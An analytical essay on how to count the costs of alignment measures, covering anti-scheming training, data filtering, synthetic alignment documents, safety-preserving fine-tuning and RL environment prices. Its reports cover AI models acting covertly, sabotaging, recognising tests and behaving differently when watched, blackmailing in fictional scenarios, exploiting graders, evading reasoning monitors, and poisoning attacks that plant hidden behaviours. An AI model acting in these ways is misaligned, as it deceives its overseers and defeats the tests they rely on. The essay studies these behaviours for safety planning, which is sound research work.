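The method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to cite and apply a written set of principles. Here the principles ruled out deceptive and covert actions, and covered what to do when that rule conflicted with other goals. The models practised in a narrow set of environments where they had an incentive to break rules in secret. The team then ran 26 test evaluations, which included misbehaviour the training had not covered, such as sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% in o3, and from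 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

The baseline is clearer here than for InstructGPT, since it is the same model without the anti-scheming training, but the costs are much less clear. Apollo Research names the inputs and gives the number of test evaluations, but a reader can't calculate a cost share because the summary has no figures for compute, staff, money or time.

The inputs can still be sorted. Writing the principles takes about the same work for any size of run, and later models can probably use most of the text. Some of it may need revising for them, however, because in a few very rare cases the trained models invented new principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. Building the environments is also a fixed cost relative to the size of the run, but more capable models may find new ways to act covertly, which would require more environments. The compute for running the environments rises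 with the number of parameters and the length of the model's reasoning.

A developer can spread the cost of building the 26 evaluations over many models, and pay again only to run them, as long as the models don't recognise the tests. After the training, the share of samples in which o3 explicitly reasoned about being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and for o4-mini it rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. Further experiments with o3 showed that such reasoning made covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may have come from the models noticing the tests.

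Ordinary capability training can have the same effect. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI run that included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model reasoned about being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. If this continues, developers will have to keep replacing their tests with more realistic ones, and testing will become a capability-driven cost. Reading the results may also take more work, since the models' reasoning could run to many pages and sometimes used words in non-standard ways.

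The cost may also depend on when in training the measure is applied. When the team gave o4-mini more capability training after the anti-scheming training, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. This was still less than a tenth of the original rate, but the model had also begun to treat the principles slightly more as suggestions than as strict rules. Apollo Research suggests that mixing safety training with capability training might make sense. One short stage of anti-scheming training might have a roughly fixed cost. If developers have to mix it in throughout reinforcement learning, the amount needed may grow with the length of that stage, which would make the cost proportional. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the experiment with capability runs of different lengths and record how much anti-scheming training each one needed.

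A complete list of this project's costs would cover only what it took to reach 0.3% or 0.4% on these tests. Apollo Research considers the method, as studied, insufficient for future models. The team trained a version of o4-mini to have a hidden goal, and the anti-scheming training largely suppressed it, but they did not make that model resist the training. A measure that also worked on a resisting model could cost far more.

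### Common sorting errors

Spending on capability is easily miscounted as spending on safety. Using raw GPT-3 as the baseline, for example, would count all of InstructGPT as an alignment cost, even though most of the project was helpfulness training, which belongs in the baseline budget. OpenAI told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, and the finished model usually followed harmful instructions too.

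If the baseline is a helpful assistant, most of the labels and training compute no longer count as costs of alignment. The remaining costs include screening labellers for sensitivity to harmful content and testing for toxic and untruthful answers. In one of these tests, labellers rated three models' continuations of 1,729 prompts for toxicity. Leike's 5–20% is therefore an estimate for the whole project, and the alignment tax in the narrower sense was probably much smaller.

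A developer can also overcount alignment costs when one training stage serves several purposes. DeepSeek combined reasoning, tool use and what it calls human alignment in a single reinforcement learning stage for V3.2. Attributing the whole stage to alignment would greatly overstate the cost, but attributing none of it would also be wrong. The developer should count only the tasks, graders and training steps it would remove if it no longer cared about alignment.

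Failed attempts are also often left out. OpenAI tried five learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the model, for the supervised fine-tuning of its largest InstructGPT model. If each trial was a complete run, the five took 24.5 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for one run. Reinforcement learning needs even more trial and error. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports running each post-training stage several times with different settings, because post-training has less theory to guide it than pretraining. Testing the intermediate versions also took a larger proportion of the compute than in pretraining.

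Leaving out failed attempts on both sides of the comparison doesn't cancel the error. In the Olmo 3 project, Morrison and colleagues attributed 68.5% of pretraining compute to development, compared with 91–93% of reinforcement learning compute. Total compute was therefore about 3.2 times that of the final run for pretraining and 11 to 14 times for reinforcement learning. If an alignment measure's final reinforcement learning run uses 1% as much compute as the final pretraining run, and both follow this pattern, the measure's total compute is around 4% of the pretraining total.

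Counting operations also underestimates the cost of development. Denain and Wu note that chips get less done per hour in experiments than in final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. GPU hours are a better unit if the total includes all the work. Olmo 3's total of 8.34 million GPU hours, for example, excludes another 4.9 million that the team used to generate training data on a supercomputer with a different type of chip.

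Delay is the easiest cost to leave out because it isn't billed as an expense. Leike points out that each day of delay loses revenue if customers would have paid for the unaligned model. Suppose a model would earn $5 million a day after its running costs, and an alignment measure costs $10 million and delays release by 20 days. If the company never recovers the lost sales, the delay costs $100 million, ten times the direct cost of the measure.

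Time can also limit a company that has enough money. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The explanation given by Epoch AI, a research organisation, is that expanding post-training requires many experiments and high-quality data, which take time, and that OpenAI was under market pressure.

Only work that postpones the release counts as delay. A team that writes its principles and builds its evaluations while the model is still in pretraining may add no days to the schedule. The final safety tests can't start until the model is nearly finished, so a week of testing usually adds a week. If the tests find a fault, repairing it and testing again add further delay.

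## Measuring costs that scale with the training run

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, running it through the model (a forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters (a backward pass) takes about four more.

The cost of an alignment measure can grow with the number of parameters (N), the amount of training text (D), both or neither. Suppose the next model has ten times as many parameters and trains on ten times as much text, so its training run takes a hundred times as much compute. A measure whose cost is proportional to D alone would then cost ten times as much, and one whose cost is proportional to N × D would cost a hundred times as much. People might say that either measure's cost "scales with compute".

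### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes text on chosen subjects from a model's training data. Like a safety classifier, it is a borderline alignment measure, because it limits a model's knowledge rather than its goals. But developers could also use it to remove text that would help a model scheme, such as descriptions of how they monitor its reasoning. Its costs are unusually well documented.

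*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered training data to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms and kept any document with fewer than two. This left 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining set for a closer check by ModernBERT-Large, a classifier with 395 million parameters. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and filtering took 0.83% as much compute as training. The filtered models did about as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing biology.

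A simple formula predicts how this share changes with the size of the model. Suppose the classifier has n parameters and processes a fraction f of the tokens. It needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2nfD operations. Compared with training, that is

2nfD / 6ND = nf / 3N.

The amount of text cancels out, and the share halves whenever the model doubles in size. For this project, n is 395 million, f is about 0.084 and N is 6.9 billion, which gives a share of 0.16%, a fifth of the published figure.

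Most of the gap comes from building the filter, which the formula leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues report in an appendix that running the classifier took 0.25% as much compute as the training run, and building it took the other 0.58%. Nearly all of that 0.58% was used to have a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write and label training examples for the classifier.

The formula also mispredicts the share of training compute used to run the classifier, for two reasons. The team's training runs took 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, mainly because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory. This lowers the predicted share to 0.12%. But the classifier used about twice as much compute as 2nfD, probably because f should be a fraction of the tokens, while 8.42% is a fraction of the documents. Longer documents are more likely to contain two of the terms, so the flagged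 documents are probably longer than average. If they are about twice as long, 2nfD matches the compute the classifier used.

The table projects the measured costs to a run with ten times as much compute, assuming the developer builds a new filter of the same size that flags the same fraction of the text. Percentages are rounded.

| Training run | Building the filter | Running the filter | Total |
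|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.58% | 0.25% | 0.83% |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Ten times the text | 0.06% | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| About 3.2 times as much of each | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.14% |

The cost of running the filter stays fixed if only the model grows, but rises in proportion to the training cost if only the text grows. Developers usually increase both, so the filter's share of the training cost falls more slowly than it would if the filter's cost were fixed. A developer that trains several models on the same text needs to filter it only once.

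Filtering used a larger share of chip time than of operations. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip hours. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 H100 hours to train a model of the same size on the same amount of text, so filtering took about 14% as many chip hours as training. The chips did nearly 60 times less arithmetic per hour during filtering than they do in training, probably in part because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. A developer filtering a much larger dataset would have good reason to make the process more efficient. Even without improvements, filtering would take only about 1.4% as many chip hours as training for a model with ten times as many parameters.

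The team also tried using the keyword list alone for the main pretraining text and the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, which cut the cost from 0.83% to 0.61%. But filtering with the keyword list alone removes every flagged document, and in one test more than half of those documents were harmless.

### When a larger model needs a larger filter

The projections assume that a classifier good enough for a small model is good enough for a large one. Rathi and Radford (2026) provide evidence on both sides in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with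 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less when they removed whole documents.

The greater precision takes more compute, because a classifier that classifies every token has to process the whole dataset, which raises f to 1. With a classifier as large as ModernBERT-Large and a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 1.9% of training compute instead of 0.16%.

Making the classifier bigger helped only a little. When Rathi and Radford went from 61 million to 224 million parameters, the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed text and false alarms, rose from 0.88 to 0.89. An earlier version with 65 million parameters, pretrained on educational web pages, had already beaten ModernBERT-Large, which is six times its size. Small differences in accuracy can still matter, because when the researchers deliberately added errors to an accurate classifier's labels,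 even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend might reverse for much larger models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. Those models would need a more accurate filter. Accurate labels may also become harder to get. Rathi and Radford used AI labellers far more capable than the models they trained, but a company training the most capable model in the world has no such labeller.

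The classifier could be much larger before filtering took a large share of training compute. If the flagged documents contain about 17% of the tokens, running the classifier doesn't reach 1% of training compute until it has about a sixth as many parameters as the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that classifier would be more than 400 times the size of ModernBERT-Large. But if the classifier has to grow in step with the model, n/N stays the same and the compute needed to run it is proportional to training compute.

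### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

A developer can also add documents about well-behaved AI to the training text. Tice and colleagues made such documents 1% of the text, which cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% in scenarios that the documents covered, before any fine-tuning.

Writing the documents and training on them both take compute, but only the training compute grows with the size of the model being trained. Tice and colleagues used six language models as writers, and the largest whose size is known has 32 billion parameters. If that model had written everything, each token would have taken at least 64 billion operations to write. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same token takes about 41 billion, so writing would have taken about one and a half times as much compute as training. For a model with 690 billion parameters, writing the same documents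 would take a small fraction of the training compute.

Nobody knows yet whether the effect depends on the number of documents or on their share of the training text. Adding a tenth as many documents in the final phase of training worked nearly as well, but they made up half of that phase's text, so the amount, the timing and the local share all changed at once.

A result from computer security supports the idea that the number of documents matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant one narrow behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much other text as the smallest. This is only an analogy, because hardly anything else in the training data conflicts with such a narrow behaviour,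 whereas documents about well-behaved AI compete with everything else people have written about AI, and a larger dataset contains more of that writing.

Other evidence suggests that even a constant share might not be enough. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) mixed machine-written text with ordinary text to make models more capable, and the best share of machine-written text rose with model size, from about 12.5% at 3 billion parameters to about 25% at 6 billion. That pattern can't continue for long, because the share would reach 100% at 24 billion parameters. The result also concerns capability rather than alignment, and the added text makes up for a shortage of good data.

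Suppose that training on alignment documents takes 1% of a $10 million run, or $100,000. The next model has ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, so its run costs $1 billion. If it needs the same number of alignment documents, training on them costs ten times as much, because each token takes ten times the compute. That is $1 million, or 0.1% of the run. If the documents have to stay at 1% of the run, they cost $10 million. If their share has to grow in proportion to the model's size, it reaches 10%, or $100 million.

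To find out which case applies, a developer could train models of two sizes. The larger model would need at least two versions, one with the same number of alignment documents as the smaller model and one with the same share of them in its training data. Training a model a tenth the size of Tice and colleagues' on a tenth of the text would take about 200 chip hours instead of 20,000, so a smaller size would add little compute, though a model that small may not show the effect.

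The developer would also have to measure lost performance. The models with alignment documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to chance. If the loss is real, making up for it could take more than the 1% of compute.

### Extra work in every training step

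Some measures add work to each step of training. The measures discussed here protect a model that is already aligned, because later training on ordinary tasks can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that some training examples do much more of this damage than others. An example's gradient is the change it would make to the model's parameters. Examples with very large gradients did the most harm. They were mostly questions with very short answers, unlike the longer answers the model had learned to give.

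The method calculates the gradients of most of the examples in each batch, and trains only on the 20% of the batch closest to the median. The table compares it with two older methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba. The times are for one pass through a dataset of 15,000 examples, and the other columns are averages over a longer sequence of tasks.

| Method | Time per pass | Harmful requests answered | Average task score |
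|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.4 minutes | 36.7% | 59.1% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's answers | 20.4 minutes | 33.5% | 61.0% |
| Separate directions for each task's changes (O-LoRA) | 14.8 minutes | 16.5% | 55.7% |
| Sample selection | 21.6 minutes | 10.2% | 60.9% |

The penalty added 42% to the training time but did little for safety, while O-LoRA added 3% and more than halved the harmful answers. O-LoRA lowered task scores on this model but raised them on the other two models tested.

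The penalty will probably add a similar percentage on larger models. It requires one extra forward pass at each step, because the original model has to process the same examples. A forward pass takes a third of the compute of a full training step, or about half when the developer trains only a small set of added parameters, as the team did here. The measured 42% lies between the two. The compute for both the extra pass and the ordinary training grows with the number of parameters, so their ratio stays about the same, which makes the penalty a proportional cost in the strict sense.

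The overhead scales only with the stage that uses the method. Sample selection adds 50% to the compute used for fine-tuning, which is usually a small stage. A similar method used throughout a reinforcement learning stage as large as pretraining would add 25% to the combined compute of the two stages. Bach and colleagues warn that the overhead may be too high for very large models.

A developer can sometimes do safety work once before training instead of at every training step. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent about 6.5 hours on one chip training a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, including those linked to refusing harmful requests. They then spent 18 minutes calculating which parameter changes would not affect the model's responses to harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, they allowed only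 those changes and penalised shifts in the refusal features. A pass through the data took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42.

The preparation took 408 minutes in total. An ordinary run of three passes takes 126 minutes, and the method adds 6 to 12 minutes to it, or 5% to 10%. A developer who fine-tunes the model only once therefore spends more than four times as long as with ordinary fine-tuning. Spread over k runs, the preparation adds

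408 / (126 × k)

to the time of each. This falls below 10% at 33 runs and below 1% at 324. If sample selection added 50% to the same runs, Peng and colleagues' method would take no more time in total from the eighth run on.

The preparation would add little time per run for a company that fine-tunes one model for hundreds of customers, but noticeably more for a company with only a few runs per model. The 18-minute calculation has to be repeated for each new base model, and its running time may grow faster with model size than training time does. The calculation decomposes a large matrix for each protected layer, and the work usually grows with the cube of the layer's width. If a model has ten times as many parameters because its layers are wider, each layer is about 3.2 times as wide and the calculation takes about 32 times as long, which would be more than nine hours on the same chip. Peng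 and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so nobody has yet measured how the calculation scales to larger ones.

### Why small-model percentages can mislead

A developer who measures a cost at two model sizes learns much more by recording its parts than by recording a single percentage. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) does this for a method that improves capabilities, in which a small language model rewrites a limited supply of text in new forms so that the main model can learn more from it. Producing the new text took 26.7% of all chip hours for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

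| Part | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the rewriting model | 26 hours | 29 hours | 1.1 times |
| Rewriting the text | 33 hours | 89 hours | 2.7 times |
| Pretraining | 162 hours | 496 hours | 3.1 times |

Training the rewriting model was nearly a fixed cost. The cost of rewriting grew with the amount of source text, which rose from 0.8 billion to 2.2 billion tokens. The total percentage can't keep falling in a straight line, which would bring it to zero at about 3 billion parameters, because the text still has to be rewritten. An alignment measure that fills part of the pretraining data with machine-written documents would probably also have one nearly fixed cost and one that grows with the amount of text, though their sizes could be very different.

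The pretraining percentage can also change because the developer changed the baseline training, even if the measure itself takes the same amount of time. One pass over the source text took seven times as long for the larger model, but total pretraining time only tripled, so the larger model must have been trained for fewer passes. If both models had been trained for the same number, the percentage would have fallen further.

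A large model can also show costs that a small one does not. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that using no filter can be best when text is limited and compute is plentiful. A safety filter has a different purpose, but it also removes text. Losing 5% of the documents may not measurably harm a small model that could never have used them all, but a large model that has run short of text may learn less.

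A trial at a second model size should check that the measure still works as well as it did at the first, and that the model is still as capable. Otherwise the developer may compare the cost of strong protection on a small model with that of weak protection on a large one.

### Training every model twice

One proposal for preventing scheming has a much higher proportional cost. A model is unlikely to scheme against its training unless it understands that it is a model in training. Under the proposal, before training any model that would set a new compute record, developers would first train a version in a censored simulation where nothing would reveal its situation. They could study how a powerful design behaves and test alignment methods on it before training the real model on ordinary data. The censored model would have little commercial value because it would know little about the modern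 world.

This would roughly double the cost of training at any budget, so p is 1.

The doubling applies to the cost of the final training run. At OpenAI in 2024, a second set of final runs would have added only about 10% to spending on research computing. But a censored model would probably need trial versions of its own. If it needed as many as the real model, spending on research computing would double too.

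Creating the censored data would take extra compute. Tice and colleagues used keyword lists to remove most discussion of AI from their training data while keeping basic facts about it, and the lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. A simulation that hides the modern world would have to exclude far more, and the developer might have to generate replacement text. If the model generating this text were as large as the one being trained, writing each token would take at least a third as much compute as training on it. A fully machine-written dataset, used once, would therefore raise the extra compute from 100% of the training run's compute to at least 133%.

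Training the censored model first would also delay release by the length of its run plus the time needed to study the result. Training both models at once would avoid most of this delay, but the real model would then exist, possibly with hidden aims, before anyone had learned from the censored one.

A developer could instead train a smaller censored model. Using a tenth of the final run's compute would add about 10% to the cost of that run. But the test would miss any tendency to scheme that appears only in larger models.

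## Checking whether a one-time cost will recur

A $10 million dataset is cheap relative to a $10 billion training run if the developer can reuse it for later models. If every model generation needs a new dataset, the cost recurs. If each new dataset also costs more than the last, the cost may grow as fast as the budget.

The best evidence on prices comes from RL environments that improve capabilities, because AI companies buy many of them from outside suppliers. Alignment data differs from these environments in several ways, but the same market shows what a realistic task costs to build and how long it stays useful.

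### The argument that tasks will get more expensive

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that AI companies will pay more for each training task as they use more compute. All three work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs building them.

A company with a fixed budget for tasks can buy a few that engineers made by hand or generate many with a program. Generated tasks are less varied, and their scores are less informative about what the model did well. The essay estimates how much compute a model will use practising on a good task to decide how much that task is worth.

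In August 2025, xAI charged customers $15 for every million tokens that its Grok 4 model wrote. A chip used for training could have earned that price instead, so the essay treats it as the cost of compute. Attempts at the hardest training tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, and attempts were getting about five times longer each year, so the essay projects 500,000 tokens a year later. It also assumes that the model attempts each task 64 times, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1. The compute for one task in one run then costs

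500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480.

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. If each attempt is 100,000 tokens, the task costs $96 per run and $480 over five runs. This matches the essay's claim that paying much less than $500 for a task was already inefficient.

Erdil and colleagues argued in the essay that data and compute are complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. Saving $1,000 on a task is a poor bargain if training on it then uses $2,400 of compute and teaches the model little. They therefore predicted that spending per task would rise in proportion to compute per task and reach a few thousand dollars within about a year.

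If they are right, building environments is a proportional cost, even though each environment is a single purchase. But complementarity alone doesn't show that spending on tasks and spending on compute rise at the same rate. If a $1,000 task already has a reliable grader and a realistic setting, a $10,000 version may teach the model only slightly more, however much compute is used to train on it. Spending on tasks would then rise more slowly than spending on compute.

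### A lower estimate

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar calculation and got a lower cost. He estimates that training on one hard software task takes $10 to $1,000 of compute, for 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's five runs of 64 attempts make 320, which is within his range. The two estimates therefore differ in the cost of an attempt, which Mechanize put at $7.50.

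Greenblatt agreed that higher compute costs justify spending more on environments, but he thought Mechanize had overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. He expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute. One of his reasons was that companies also train on many smaller tasks with shorter attempts. He also said customers could easily be paying three times what the compute costs the company, which would reduce Mechanize's $2,400 figure to $800. A company can buy more chips through an established industry, while finding and managing people who can build good environments takes time.

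That last point also affects how the cost grows. If environment builders can't keep up with compute purchases, environments' share of the budget will fall while compute grows quickly, and may recover when growth slows. The other two points lower the cost but don't change how it scales. A company that always spends a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute still has a proportional cost.

Greenblatt also notes that companies can reuse environments in later training runs, though the environments may eventually become obsolete. A company with a large stock of lasting environments would need to buy only additions and replacements.

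### What companies pay

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment suppliers and AI developers for Epoch AI. The table shows the prices they collected. The figure for a simple website comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200–$2,000 |
| Especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
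| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

A typical task therefore costs between 8% and 83% of Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for compute. The bottom of this range is close to Greenblatt's ratio of one tenth, and the top is close to Mechanize's prediction. But if Greenblatt is right about the cost of an attempt, 320 attempts use $32 to $320 of compute, and many companies are paying more for a task than for the compute used on it. His ratio could still hold on average, because suppliers' prices don't include the cheap tasks that companies generate themselves, as DeepSeek did for V3.2.

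Total budgets give another rough check. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with a projected $19 billion or so for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, a ratio of about 5%. The ratio was probably higher for Anthropic itself, since its research computing cost an estimated $4.1 billion in 2025. Environments cost even more relative to RL compute alone, because research computing includes much more than RL.

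Some parts of an environment can last longer than others. A replica of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 replica with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. When the tasks become too easy, the developer can write new ones for the same replica. A coding environment often contains only one task, so less of it can be reused when that task becomes too easy.

Environments are also becoming more elaborate. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs, a supplier, builds simulated companies with large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack conversations. This fits Mechanize's prediction of more complex tasks, but it doesn't show that spending per task is rising as fast as compute. To test that, a researcher would need several years of prices and the compute used on each task, but companies keep most of this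 information private.

### How environments wear out

Mechanize's figure of five uses per task is little help in estimating how many years a task will last. It counts research runs as well as production runs, so all five could take place while a company develops a single model.

One reason tasks stop being useful is that models get too good at them. In a common form of RL, the model learns by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, it learns nothing from them. When each attempt independently has a chance s of success, the chance that 64 attempts all have the same result is

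s⁶⁴ + (1 − s)⁶⁴.

At a success rate of 50%, practically no groups of attempts are wasted. At 1% or 99%, about 53% are. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one said a developer might drop a task once the rate reached around 70%. A more capable model may exceed 70% on many old tasks before training starts, so the developer has to find harder ones.

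Graders can also fail, because a model may get a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution or reading a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Suppliers go through many rounds of finding and correcting these flaws. Interviewees still considered this work a top priority, although models had become less inclined to exploit graders over the previous year. A new model may find a flaw that earlier models missed, and then a grader that worked for years needs another repair.

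Knowledge of how to build environments may also become outdated. Greenblatt expects developers to get better at making training data, but he thinks these improvements will carry over less well than other advances in algorithms to models built several years later.

### How alignment data differs

Mechanize's argument is a poor guide to spending on small alignment datasets. Suppose a developer spent only as much on Anthropic's 3 million tokens of ethical advice as on the compute to train on them. For a model with a trillion parameters, one pass through the data takes

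6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A chip doing 400 trillion operations a second would need 12.5 hours, which costs $25 at $2 an hour. A $25 budget limit for data that prevents blackmail would make no sense. The data's value depends on the harm it prevents, so a larger training run doesn't automatically justify or require a more expensive dataset.

The argument applies better to RL environments for alignment, where models may make thousands of long attempts. A developer that spends millions of dollars on those attempts has good reason to pay for realistic settings and reliable graders.

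The amount of alignment data needed may grow with the variety of situations that models encounter. Kutasov and colleagues warn that companies are rapidly expanding and changing their RL environments for capabilities, so developers can't assume that standard harmlessness data will keep generalising as well as it has. A developer may need no new alignment data to train the same kind of chat model with ten times as much compute, but may need some to teach a model to run a simulated company, even if the training run is no larger.

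Alignment tasks can also become less useful for training while the model still misbehaves too often. If a model avoids sabotage in 99% of attempts, the remaining 1% may be far too high for a system with access to a company's computers, but more than half of the groups of 64 attempts contain no failure for the model to learn from. The developer then needs tasks that provoke the bad behaviour more often. The old tasks may become useful again for the next generation, which starts from a newly pretrained model. That model will probably be better at mathematics than its predecessor was at the same stage, but not necessarily more honest.

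Companies might save money by sharing alignment environments. Exclusive use is worth paying for when an environment gives a company an advantage over its competitors, which is less likely for a task that teaches a model not to deceive people. But the more companies use a test, the more likely its contents are to end up in some model's training data.

### Does alignment data work in new situations?

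The most detailed public evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It chose the misaligned option 22% of the time on average. They then trained the model on different datasets.

| Added training data | Size | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, with answers that avoid the bad option | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
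| Similar situations, with answers that also discuss ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The 15% result came from about 10,000 conversations that another model had checked for good behaviour. The team also tried selecting conversations with the preference model Anthropic already used to score answers in its ordinary training, but this worked even less well. They think the preference model was poor at judging these situations. So a grader Anthropic had already paid for was no longer good enough when the task changed, even though nothing in it had broken.

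The two datasets that reached about 1% did not generalise equally well. The advice data gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar situations. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that buys data resembling each failure may therefore have to buy more when the next failure appears.

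The team also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. One set contained about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens. Larger sets of documents generally worked better, and the team expected still larger ones to help more. The data may therefore remain useful for later models, but a developer could keep adding to it for several model generations before the benefits level off.

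These improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, and the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout. However, the reinforcement learning environments targeted harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long period of capability training would weaken the effect. Capability training did slightly weaken the effect of OpenAI's anti-scheming training on o4-mini.

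The method for making a dataset may last longer than the dataset, because a developer can run the same procedure again with a better model or updated principles. Kutasov and colleagues think newer models could combine some of the steps, which would make a replacement cheaper than the original. When the team made the ethical advice without the last step, in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles, the misalignment rate was 19%, compared with only 2% when they left out the revision of the users' questions.

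The team's experiments mostly used small and medium-sized Claude models. Anthropic has applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but the team has no systematic evidence about how the techniques scale.

Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), gives a more recent and less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which found large differences in how well datasets generalise and covered only a few kinds of misbehaviour. A developer with one dataset that generalises well should still budget for new data in each generation, because other parts of the alignment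 training may not generalise as well.

An old dataset can also have a different effect on a new base model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how a model should behave, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about different specifications could then adopt different values after identical fine-tuning. A developer that changes an earlier stage of training should therefore test its old alignment data again.

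### How tests go stale

A test can lose its value once it is public. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenarios, so the pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of them. Later models might have been trained on such descriptions, and a model that recognises a scenario may behave well in it without being any safer elsewhere.

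A developer can use the same capability environment to train a model, measure its performance and generate examples for fine-tuning. But if it trains a model on a safety test, a good score no longer shows much about how the model behaves in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect but doesn't reduce it much. The developer therefore needs to pay for two sets of safety environments, one for training and one kept only for testing.

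Models can also recognise a test they have never seen, and they may not mention it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool trained to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A developer that reads only the model's answers and written reasoning would miss such cases.

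The tool, which consists of two language models, has its own recurring cost. Both start as copies of the model under study. One turns the internal activity into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from it. The developer trains them together with reinforcement learning. The software is reusable, but each new model needs a new pair of matching size, so the compute recurs and grows with the number of parameters.

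Such tools may become more necessary. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A program that checks written reasoning for bad intentions could work as designed and still detect less with each new generation of models.

### Measuring how long an asset lasts

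A developer can start by recording how many model generations use each dataset, environment and test. Counting runs could mislead, because an environment used 50 times while developing one model may not work for the next. The developer can also record why it retired each item, since tasks that became too easy need harder replacements, while an item dropped for a faulty grader may need only a repair.

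The next figure to record is the share of the asset that the developer rebuilds in each generation, measured by cost. Suppose an environment consists of a $300,000 replica of an office program and 300 tasks at $1,000 each. If the developer replaces every task but keeps the replica, it rebuilds half of the environment's value. If an asset costs F at first, a share r needs rebuilding in each later generation, and prices stay the same, the total cost over G generations is

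F × (1 + r × (G − 1)).

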